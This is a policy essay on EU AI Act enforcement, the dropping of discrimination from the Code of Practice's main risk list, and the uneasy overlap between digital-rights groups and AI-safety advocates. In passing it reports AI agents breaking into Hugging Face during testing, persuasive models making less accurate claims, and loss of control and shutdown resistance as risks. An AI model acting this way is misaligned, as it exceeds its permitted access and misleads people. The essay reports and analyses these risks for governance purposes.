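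The institute kept studying some of AI's effects on society. Its founding document lists persuasion both as a tool for criminals and as a social effect, so the topic fits the new remit as well as the old one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, some of them at the institute, had 19 language models argue about politics with almost 77,000 people. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that about a third of people surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social contact.

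Both subjects matter to digital-rights groups, including AlgorithmWatch, which had warned of emotional manipulation. But the studies cover only people who choose to talk to a chatbot, not people like the Dutch parents, who never used the software that selected them.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a testing body backed by law. It supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those providers' duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers as steps that can be taken one after another.

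| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | The British institute's position |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Relies on what companies agree to share |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code | Tests with the company's consent |
| 93 | Request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Reports its findings, and the company decides |
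| 101 | Fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Cannot fine anyone |

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its new enforcement powers for cases where these are not enough.

Unlike the British institute, the European Commission can require companies to provide information, and it used this power within weeks of gaining it. In late August it sent OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies questions about the safety, outside evaluation and monitoring of advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions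 OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily disclosed documents about the summer's incidents, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient.

This answers most of the objection about consent. It also goes well beyond API access. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that a draft of the detailed rules allows the Commission to ask for a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and for access to the computers that run it. The requests about training data cover a little of what Marsh wanted audited, although their purpose is to protect copyright, not the people who label the data.

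The Commission has less power to stop a release than the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted. A company must notify the Commission that it is developing one of the most advanced models, but it doesn't need permission to launch it. The Commission can have a model withdrawn, but this helps less if someone has already used the model to design a pathogen than if the danger is a chatbot that gives bad advice. Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. A recall would not have prevented them, because the agents were being tested and were not on the market.

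Politics and staffing may limit the Commission further. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine for Google. Soares also reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped to organise a letter urging early use of the enforcement powers, wants this small staff to focus on the companies with the most capable models.

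That is sensible for a body that supervises models, but the choice of risks remains much the same as at Bletchley. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, including those in welfare and policing. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Commission can already demand a frontier model's source code, while a welfare office that scores claimants for fraud has more than a year before the Act's standards for high-risk systems apply to it. Data-protection and anti-discrimination laws still apply to the office, as they did to the Dutch tax authorities.

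People affected by AI have gained a little. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has opened a tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers. But people complain after something has gone wrong, and they have to know that a model was involved, which the Dutch parents did not know for years. The Commission's new powers do not require it to ask people like them what its evaluators should look for.

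## Fundamental rights and systemic risk in the EU's code for AI models

Under the AI Act, companies that build the most powerful models must identify and reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office checks their work. The EU's Code of Practice explains how to do this and which risks to look for. Independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The first two drafts required every such company to assess discrimination. The final text requires companies to consider discrimination but lets them drop it after a first screening, while they must always assess weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Digital-rights groups had complained since 2023 that attention to severe risks was displacing attention to rights, and they could now cite successive versions of a legal text as evidence.

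### The definition in the Act

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reprints the Act's definition of systemic risk, which has three parts. First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

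Suppose a leading model writes slightly worse job references for women. That harms a fundamental right, and if thousands of employers use the model, the harm spreads widely. But older and weaker models may have had the same bias, so the risk may not be "specific" to advanced capabilities. Most of the legal dispute over the code concerns how much the word "specific" excludes.

The extra duties apply to models that carry systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does so if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek says R1 took too little computing power to reach the threshold, but the Commission could still designate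 it. Caroli had helped write the Act as a member of the European Parliament's staff, and the other two were members of the group working on the code.

The Act also has recitals, introductory passages that help courts interpret the law but create no duties of their own. Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk, including harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, legislators took the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international set of commitments for developers of advanced AI.

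Companies don't have to sign the Code of Practice, but those that refuse must still comply with the Act. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. A signatory can therefore expect few questions about a risk that the code lets it leave out. However, Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the signatory has no guarantee.

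### From the first draft to the third

The Commission appointed the experts who led the drafting, and almost 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance.

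| Version | Discrimination | Risks outside the main list |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list, in last place | "Additional" risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | On the main list | "Additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Off the main list | Other risks "for potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | Off the main list, but every provider must screen for it | Five types of risk that every provider must screen |

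The first draft already put severe risks at the top of its list, beginning with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. "Large-scale illegal discrimination" came last, and the list omitted privacy and sexually abusive images. In its comments, CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the American Center for Democracy & Technology, called this order "backwards". It argued that researchers had documented bias in existing models, but that there was no clear evidence that models made cyberattacks or biological weapons much more dangerous than existing technology did. It expected companies to spend their limited resources on whatever the list put first.

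CDT Europe wanted the drafters to start with the least speculative risks and to add invasions of privacy, mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It also wanted them to delete "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry on discrimination. A company might otherwise neglect discrimination against small minorities, the people the right to non-discrimination exists to protect.

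This is the distraction argument applied to a company's testing budget, and it is more concrete than most versions because the list influences what companies test. The part about cyberattacks has held up poorly, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two years later. But the evidence of bias is no weaker for that, and a list can include both bias and cyberattacks.

CDT Europe was also concerned that companies might block too much information in the name of reducing severe risks, restricting research and free expression. The knowledge behind a vaccine, for example, can resemble the knowledge behind a biological weapon. The final code partly addresses this concern in a recital, where signatories acknowledge the value of precise safeguards that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening a model's usefulness in medicine.

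The second draft, which ActuIA dates to 19 December, kept discrimination on the main list. The change came with the third draft, published on 11 March 2025 according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The main list now had four entries:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- loss of control over a model;
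- harmful manipulation, such as large-scale fraud or influence on important decision-makers.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the other risks in a second appendix, which covers discrimination, privacy, free expression and sexually abusive images, as well as major accidents, critical infrastructure, the environment and democratic processes.

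A provider had to assess a risk in this appendix if it could reasonably foresee the risk and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Because the provider itself judged whether both conditions applied, critics were nearly right to call everything in the appendix optional. The drafters added to the confusion with a note about risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate", which made the conditional duty sound optional.

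### The drafters' reasons and the replies

In their notes to the third draft, the drafters said they wanted the main list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's own rules for finished AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (for online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (for the largest technology companies).

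CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (18 March 2025) goes through these laws one at a time. The AI Act, for example, treats a tool for sorting job applications as high-risk. A company that builds one on someone else's model therefore has to manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information. If the tool is biased because of the underlying model, the company may be unable to remove the bias. A chatbot that gives informal career advice may not count as high-risk.

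The other laws have gaps too. Regulators decide case by case whether the GDPR applies to a model. The Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. The Digital Markets Act imposes no duties specific to fundamental rights.

CDT is convincing about the gaps, but it says little about anti-discrimination law, under which an employer can be liable whatever software it used. That law may be hard to apply, however, because an employer can't inspect how a model was trained and a rejected applicant may never learn that a model was involved. The drafters' reliance on the rules for high-risk systems looks weaker than it did in 2025, because the Omnibus has postponed those rules. The Omnibus also bans AI that makes sexually abusive images. The new bans support the drafters' view that another part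 of the Act could deal with such risks, but legislators would hardly have added them if the existing rules had been enough.

On 25 March, the people who had negotiated the Act complained in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology. Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the member states, signed it with Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, and six other current or former members of the Parliament. The parliamentarians came from four political groups, from conservatives to Greens. The signatories wrote that they had never meant to make it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that a code could not narrow what legislators had agreed.

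A civil-society letter to Virkkunen followed within days. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* lists 16 signatories, some of them individuals. They include ARTICLE 19, CDT Europe, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's-rights organisation 5Rights. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work on risks from advanced AI, also signed. EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and Access Now are not on the published list, though they may have sent their own comments.

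The signatories answered three arguments for the third draft. One, made in an explainer the drafters published with it, was that companies could easily comply with a code that resembled the safety frameworks many of them already used. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks in the explainer contained a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Google's and Meta's frameworks left out bias and discrimination. The drafters' argument is weak in any case, because a law that requires only what companies already do voluntarily adds little beyond the threat of a fine.

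Another argument was that rights risks arise more clearly in finished products than in models, so the makers of those products should deal with them. The signatories answered that such risks also depend on how a company trains and adjusts the model, and that the Act makes the provider responsible for systemic risks whatever duties others have. They also warned that independent evaluators would examine only the risks the provider had selected, so a company that left out discrimination would also keep outsiders from checking for it.

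The remaining argument was the legal one, that a systemic risk must result from a model's high-impact capabilities.

### Capability or reach

The drafters' reading of the sentence is more natural. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to" high-impact capabilities and mentions reach only afterwards, as one reason the impact may be significant. If reach alone could make a risk systemic, the words about capabilities would add almost nothing.

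The negotiators think the drafters confused the question of which models fall under the extra duties with the question of which harms providers must assess. Whether a model is covered may depend on its capabilities or its reach, but in the negotiators' view, the provider of any covered model has to assess every kind of harm in the definition, including harm to fundamental rights. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues agree that large-scale adoption of a model can alone create a systemic risk.

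R1 shows why this is a serious argument. If the Commission had designated R1 because so many people used it, the third draft would have required DeepSeek to test whether the model helped with nuclear weapons. But DeepSeek could have skipped bias on the ground that R1's bias had nothing to do with advanced capabilities. Bias becomes more harmful as more people use a model, so it would be odd for legislators to include a model because of its reach and then ignore the risks that come from that reach.

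CDT also cites other parts of the Act to support its argument. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Commission may also write its own rules if technical standards neglect fundamental rights. CDT asks why the Commission could reject a standard for neglecting these rights but accept a code that does the same.

Courts interpret the adopted text in light of its context and purpose, and usually give little weight to what negotiators say afterwards, even though the negotiators know what they meant. The negotiators could have written "capabilities or reach" in the definition, as they more or less did in the rule on designation.

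However, the drafters could include discrimination on the main list without changing their reading. CDT cites research on prejudice against African American English, a dialect associated with descendants of enslaved people in the United States. Larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. A bias that gets worse as models improve is a good candidate for a risk specific to advanced capabilities. How widely a model is used also often depends on its capability, since employers are more likely to let a model judge applicants if it seems good at the job.

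The drafters kept manipulation and cyberattacks on the main list because advanced models can make them worse, even though both existed long before AI, so they did not treat "specific" as "unique". They could have said the same about some kinds of discrimination. Under the Act, they had reason to ask for a link to capabilities, but they also had room to decide which risks to rights had one.

### What the final code requires

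The final text appeared on 10 July 2025. The same four risks are compulsory, and the chapter on safety and security calls them "specified" systemic risks. For every other risk, including those to fundamental rights, the provider follows these steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. Fundamental rights are one of five types of risk it must cover, and it has to draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, free expression and sexually abusive images.
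2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. Possible sources include discriminatory bias and, new in the final text, capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.
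4. If a risk passes, the provider describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider has to reduce the risk before going ahead, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.
5. It describes to the AI Office how it looked for risks of all five types.

In the job-reference example, the provider has to put discrimination on its list. If it finds that older models wrote equally biased references, it can conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and stop there. The code doesn't then require it to test how biased the new model is. The provider must describe its selection process to the AI Office, but the code doesn't expressly require it to explain why it rejected each risk. If it finds instead that the new model's bias is better hidden than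 the older models' was, stopping is much harder to justify.

For each of the four specified risks, a provider must define measurable levels of danger based partly on what the model can do. For a rights risk that passes the screening, the provider may use other criteria where such levels don't fit. This difference is reasonable because a company can define a level at which a model helps a novice make a nerve agent, but it is hard to name an ability that makes a model dangerously discriminatory.

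The drafters did not change their interpretation of the law. The code lists a link to high-impact capabilities among the "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, but growing with a model's reach is only a "contributing" characteristic. Reach can strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, but it is not sufficient on its own.

Fundamental rights also appear in the description of harmful manipulation, one of the compulsory risks. It mentions damage to those rights and to democratic processes, including the exploitation of people because of characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. A provider therefore has to examine whether its model could manipulate members of a minority, but not necessarily whether it would rate them as worse employees.

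The final text is a limited improvement on the third draft for rights. Providers now clearly have a duty to look for rights risks, though the test a risk must pass is nearly the same. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS welcomes the final text as more balanced than the drafts, but regrets that private-sector interests came before civil society's requests on fundamental rights. It also praises the code for including broader effects on society instead of relying on "narrow technical thresholds alone". That is true of the list of risks a provider first draws up, but much less true of the risks it must eventually test for.

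Under the code, a provider has to assess a risk to fundamental rights in full only if it has first decided that the risk is systemic. Short accounts of the code can easily mislead readers about this condition. For example, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives risks to fundamental rights and safety as examples of systemic risk and adds that the Act requires providers to assess "these systemic risks".

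### Why discrimination lost its place

The drafters may have concluded from the frontier-safety framing that only dangers from the most advanced models belonged on the main list, or they may have been trying to make the code less demanding for companies.

The framing influenced which risks stayed. The Bletchley summit and the companies' safety frameworks had already focused on much the same dangers. The drafters also read the Act as focused on frontier models. In their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs write that they expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They ask the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

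But the framing doesn't explain the timing, because experts working under the same framing had kept discrimination on the main list in both November and December. Nothing suggests that they became more worried about extinction over the winter, but Access Now noted that the political mood had turned towards deregulation by the Paris summit in February.

The third draft also lightened many of the duties on severe risks. The drafters dropped a fixed six-monthly re-evaluation and the monitoring of retired models. Providers no longer had to define levels of danger on a scale comparable across companies, and they had to publish their safety frameworks and reports only where this was necessary to assess or reduce risk. A few duties became stricter, including the one on independent assessments, which CDT praised. The rules on severe risks mostly shrank along with the rules on rights, whereas one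 would expect them to have grown if concern about severe risks had been pushing rights out.

People involved in the process blamed pressure from companies. Signatories of the joint letter feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies would sign. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues write that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". They report that at a workshop that March, one participant defended lighter requirements on the grounds that Europe would otherwise miss out on innovation. WITNESS complains of closed-door talks with industry. The European Commission offered model providers dedicated workshops, but the chairs also planned workshops for civil society.

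All these witnesses opposed the change, and none cites a document in which a company asked the drafters to remove discrimination from the list. The chairs mention only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They may sincerely have thought that the Act required a narrower list, or that a code going beyond the Act would give companies a good excuse not to sign.

Pressure to lighten the code probably explains why the drafters shortened the list when they did, while the safety framing explains which risks stayed on it. A drafter who had to cut something could more easily defend keeping biological weapons on the list than discrimination, because companies already tested for such weapons and the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions advanced capabilities. This effect is milder than the distraction argument usually claims, but people at risk of discrimination still lost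 a protection they would otherwise have had.

Safety advocates as a group don't deserve the blame, since The Future Society and Pour Demain asked the Commission to restore the missing risks. Bengio, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, didn't chair the working group on risk assessment. The joint letter's signatories could even quote his scientific report on AI safety, which describes biased outputs and privacy violations as well-established harms.

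### Evidence from 2026

If the drafters shortened the list to win signatures, they largely succeeded. In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not listed. This does not show whether the same companies would have signed a code with discrimination on the main list.

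It is also hard to tell how signatories have used their discretion over rights. The best evidence would be the reports they must send to the AI Office, especially on whether any signatory identified discrimination or privacy as a systemic risk and what it tested as a result. Little of this appears to be public. As far as has been reported, the Commission's questions to AI companies in August 2026 did not concern bias.

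The code can still change, and its chairs recommended reviewing it about every two years with input from independent experts and other interested parties. On that schedule, the first review would fall in the summer of 2027, a few months before the postponed rules for high-risk systems are due to apply.

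## Where rights groups and safety advocates agree

Rights groups and safety advocates ask governments for many of the same things: laws instead of voluntary promises, published information, outside assessment, duties on the companies that build models, and bans on some systems. However, they often mean different things by these terms. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on risks from advanced AI, joined rights groups in signing the protest when the drafters of the EU's code took discrimination off the main list. Each has since signed another letter with rights groups, but the best-known groups on each side rarely sign the other's texts.

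### Law instead of promises

In 2018, Access Now and others responded to the many voluntary ethics guidelines that organisations were publishing with the Toronto Declaration, which called for respect for equality and non-discrimination in machine-learning systems. Access Now repeated its case for enforceable legal instruments in 2024 in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*. With a legal right to equal treatment, someone rejected by recruitment software can go to court, rather than just complain to a company that has promised to be fair.

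Safety advocates want binding rules too. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which has urged governments since September 2025 to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. The organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance.

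Both sides want penalties, but they disagree about which existing rules are worth building on. The red-lines organisers cite the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights as a binding framework that already exists. Access Now thinks this treaty and the EU's AI Act have so many exemptions that they "make a mockery" of rights-based governance. It objects to the special treatment of police and migration authorities, and to Israel signing the treaty while using AI to choose targets in Gaza.

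The organisers also want to use the safety frameworks that companies have written for themselves as a starting point for legislation. Access Now has good reason to be less patient, because since 2018 it has seen companies offer such promises as a substitute for law.

### Information for the public and information for inspectors

The AI Act lists high-risk uses, but a company whose product is on the list can exempt itself from the duties if it decides that the product poses no significant risk. It must then record the exemption in a public database. The Commission's first version of the AI Omnibus would have removed this requirement. According to Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, a joint letter that EDRi and AlgorithmWatch also signed, the Commission expected the change to save each company about €100.

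The signatories argued that without the database, nobody would notice if companies in one country had claimed 3,000 exemptions and companies in another only six, and people affected by a system could not challenge an exemption they had never heard of. The Parliament and the member states restored the requirement during the negotiations, but their versions left out the company's reason for exempting itself, as Amnesty International's *Open Letter* complained.

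On the safety side, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include the Future of Life Institute, demands "capability honesty", meaning that companies should accurately describe what their systems can and cannot do. It also says that if a system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why and who is responsible.

These two demands for transparency hardly overlap. A register shows who sells software for a sensitive use, while capability honesty concerns what a model can do. Some of the most important safety information should stay confidential. If testers find that a model gives good instructions for making a nerve agent, an inspector needs the full report, but publishing it would help people who want to make one. But a register that only inspectors can read is useless to a rejected job applicant. A government could therefore give a testing body everything it asks for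 without telling the public anything new.

Rights groups do want confidential access in one case. Amnesty's open letter defends the power of fundamental-rights bodies to request documents directly from companies and public authorities, including the police. Safety advocates want similar access for the institutes that test models, though to look for dangerous capabilities rather than discrimination.

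### Assessment by outsiders

The Pro-Human signatories want independent overseers to review highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them, unless it is obvious that people could control them. They want the overseers to have real authority to prohibit a system, and they explicitly reject industry self-regulation. Access Now wants companies to investigate their effects on human rights and to involve civil society and affected communities from the outset, not as a "tick the box" afterthought.

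Access Now and the declaration's signatories both distrust a company that assesses itself, but they would choose different people to check its work. Engineers can test whether a system resists being shut down. A lawyer at a refugee organisation, who may see such cases every week, is more likely to know what happens to a migrant whose application a system has flagged. The checks would also happen at different times. Review before development makes sense if the finished system might escape control, but most discrimination depends on how an office later uses a system.

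The TIC Council, a trade association for companies that test, inspect and certify products, has signed texts from both sides. It signed the red-lines call and, with Access Now, EDRi, doctors and hospitals, HOPE's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The letter's signatories asked legislators to keep AI in products such as medical devices and toys directly under the AI Act, because the existing rules for medical devices don't explicitly cover risks specific to AI. The council's members would earn money from more outside assessment, which seems to be part of why it signed both texts. That doesn't make the demand wrong, but it makes the council's support weak evidence that the two movements are converging.

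### Duties on developers

In 2023, companies and governments argued over whether the AI Act should put duties on the makers of general-purpose models (or foundation models) or only on those who use them for a risky purpose. MediaWell describes a policy brief against exempting such models, led by researchers at the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere, with more than 50 other signatories. Several of these researchers had criticized the extinction warnings. In July 2023, EDRi's coalition asked for clear obligations on the companies that make general-purpose models.

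Safety advocates were working for similar rules. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article on the news site Transformer, credits advocates inside regulatory bodies with the Act's requirements on transparency and red teaming. Safety advocates could therefore agree with the brief about which companies should have duties while disagreeing with it about extinction.

They also hold similar views on liability. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), the signatories regret that the Commission withdrew a directive meant to help people harmed by AI systems. The Pro-Human signatories want both developers and users of AI to be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls. They also want criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

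Rights groups and safety advocates mean nearly the same thing by liability, but it is more useful for the harms that rights groups work on. A family falsely accused of fraud can sue, but the damage from an engineered pandemic could exceed everything the company owns, and after extinction there would be no court. Safety advocates therefore need rules that apply before harm occurs, even if liability law is excellent.

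### Bans

Access Now wants the United Nations to define which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, such as biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing, and to take steps to prohibit them. The red-lines organisers also give mass surveillance as an example of what to ban, along with social scoring, child sexual abuse material and weapons that kill without meaningful human control.

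The agreement on surveillance is thinner than it looks. The organisers don't endorse any specific red line and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. They held six workshops in five countries, and report that the same subjects came up every time:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

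Mass surveillance is missing. Governments that use it are unlikely to propose a ban, and an organiser who needs their agreement has a reason not to press for one. Rights groups and safety advocates agree more on weapons, although the red-lines example would permit a system that picks targets for an officer to approve. In June 2026, Access Now and its co-signatories went further and demanded an immediate halt to the use of AI in military targeting.

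Rights groups mostly want to ban uses of AI systems that already exist, and an investigator can find out whether a police force has such a system. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls instead for a ban on developing superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, so regulators would have to decide which experiments come too close to it. The ban would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely.

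The second condition ought to appeal to AlgorithmWatch, which wants people to choose what kinds of AI they get. The signatories also list threats to civil liberties among their reasons, according to The Decoder.

### Who signed what

On 15 April 2026, 41 organisations and experts asked the EU's institutions to reject the AI Omnibus (EDRi, *Open Letter*, 2026). In their letter, "Safeguard the AI Act", which Amnesty hosts, they complained that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and had not consulted the public adequately, and that the changes went far beyond the technical adjustments it had announced. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and EDRi signed, but no organisation known mainly for work on extreme risks from AI did.

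Safety organisations had opposed parts of the same agenda, however. The Future Society signed the letter of 9 July 2025 against delaying or reopening the Act. On 8 April 2026, Pour Demain signed the letter about medical devices and toys, which asked legislators to keep one part of the law. "Safeguard the AI Act" followed a week later and asked them to reject the whole package. A small organisation can more easily agree to the first request, though Pour Demain may have had another reason for not signing the later letter.

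The table shows which of six digital-rights groups (Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ARTICLE 19, EDRi, Open Rights Group and Privacy International) are on each list, and some of the safety organisations on the same list.

| Text | Digital-rights groups | Safety organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Letter against delaying the AI Act, July 2025 | Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ARTICLE 19, EDRi | The Future Society |
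| Call for AI red lines, September 2025 | None of the six | Center for AI Safety, PauseAI |
| Statement against the Digital Omnibus, 2025 | All but Open Rights Group | None |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | None of the six | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI |
| Letter on medical devices and toys, 8 April 2026 | Access Now, EDRi | Pour Demain |
| "Safeguard the AI Act", 15 April 2026 | Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ARTICLE 19, EDRi | None |

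The statement against the Digital Omnibus (Amnesty International, *Joint statement*) had 127 signatories and also covered data protection and online tracking. It is fairly clear that safety organisations sometimes help rights groups defend the AI Act, but that rights groups have not joined the safety side's two main appeals of this period. A missing name doesn't show that an organisation refused to sign, since it may never have been asked.

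Rights groups and safety advocates can work separately even when they are active at almost the same time. The red-lines campaign started on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The next day, 31 organisations including EDRi and ARTICLE 19 wrote to the European Commission about the AI Act's timetable, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*.

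Smaller groups and individuals support statements from the other camp more readily. Connected by Data helped write the letter before the Bletchley summit that called existential risk remote, but it also signed the red-lines call. So did Paradigm Initiative, an African digital-rights group, and the parliamentarian Brando Benifei. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, signed both the July 2025 letter and the Pro-Human declaration. Meredith Whittaker, who heads the foundation behind the messaging service Signal, also signed the declaration.

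The superintelligence statement is harder to classify because its signatories are mainly individuals. The Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 signatures. Supporters could also sign through the campaign organisation Ekō, according to *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025). Ekō was also one of the 127 signatories of the statement against the Digital Omnibus, so it evidently sees no contradiction between the two causes.

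More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 call for a way to slow AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, so European rights groups had no obvious part in it. One signatory, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Access Now had raised a related concern two years earlier, when it described heavy industry lobbying to weaken AI rules and claims that protecting people's rights threatened national competitiveness.

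### What each side would give up

Groups find it harder to agree on a list of demands once a legislator offers to accept only half of it. The final Omnibus was close to such an offer, although nobody seems to have presented it as one. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which matter most to rights groups. But the Commission's powers over providers of the most capable models still began in August 2026, so an organisation that cares only about frontier AI lost little.

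Some people on the safety side fear the opposite bargain. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the writer Anton Leicht objects to a popular movement that would take up everyone's worries about AI, because he thinks it would drop existential risk, the one subject he believes it should keep. He also worries that it would damage safety advocates' reputation for expertise.

A poll mentioned in the same article gives him some support, since people in every demographic group ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI. If a coalition has to drop an issue, the least popular one is an obvious choice. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the group Humans First, draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that lawmakers will respond to whichever organised groups turn up, and that safety advocates can't match the industry's money without allies who worry about jobs,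 surveillance and children.

McCoy is probably right about political power, and Leicht is probably right about what happens in the final stage of negotiations. Their debate is American, but the problem is the same in Brussels. A coalition would need to agree beforehand on which concessions its members will refuse for one another's sake. For instance, a safety organisation could decline to welcome a deal that protects tests of frontier models but delays the rules for welfare software. The joint letters in the table contain no such promise.

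Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks regular meetings might help the two sides find a common aim. She compares them with the climate movement, whose members disagree about much but all want less warming. People who worry about AI have no such single measure. For example, a law could stop the police from scanning crowds but do nothing to prevent people from losing control of AI.

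### Open models and the power of the state

Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. This lets researchers examine the model without the developer's permission and makes smaller firms less dependent on a few large ones. Access Now praises the standards that the free and open-source software community has developed over decades. But a company cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards.

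The red-lines organisers suggest prohibiting systems that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of them. Interpreted strictly, this would rule out publishing the weights of any model capable enough to be dangerous by itself, because nobody could switch off all the copies. The organisers don't say this explicitly, and one of their signatories is Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models. Signatories evidently don't have to agree on this point, but the disagreement would appear as soon as diplomats started writing definitions.

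Rights groups also have more reason to fear the authorities that would enforce a ban. Licensing and verification would require states to learn a great deal about who is training which model on which computers. This would be fairly harmless if inspectors only had to visit a few enormous data centres, but much less so if models became cheap to build and governments had to watch ordinary users. A group that has spent years trying to limit police databases would see the new inspection powers themselves as a danger.

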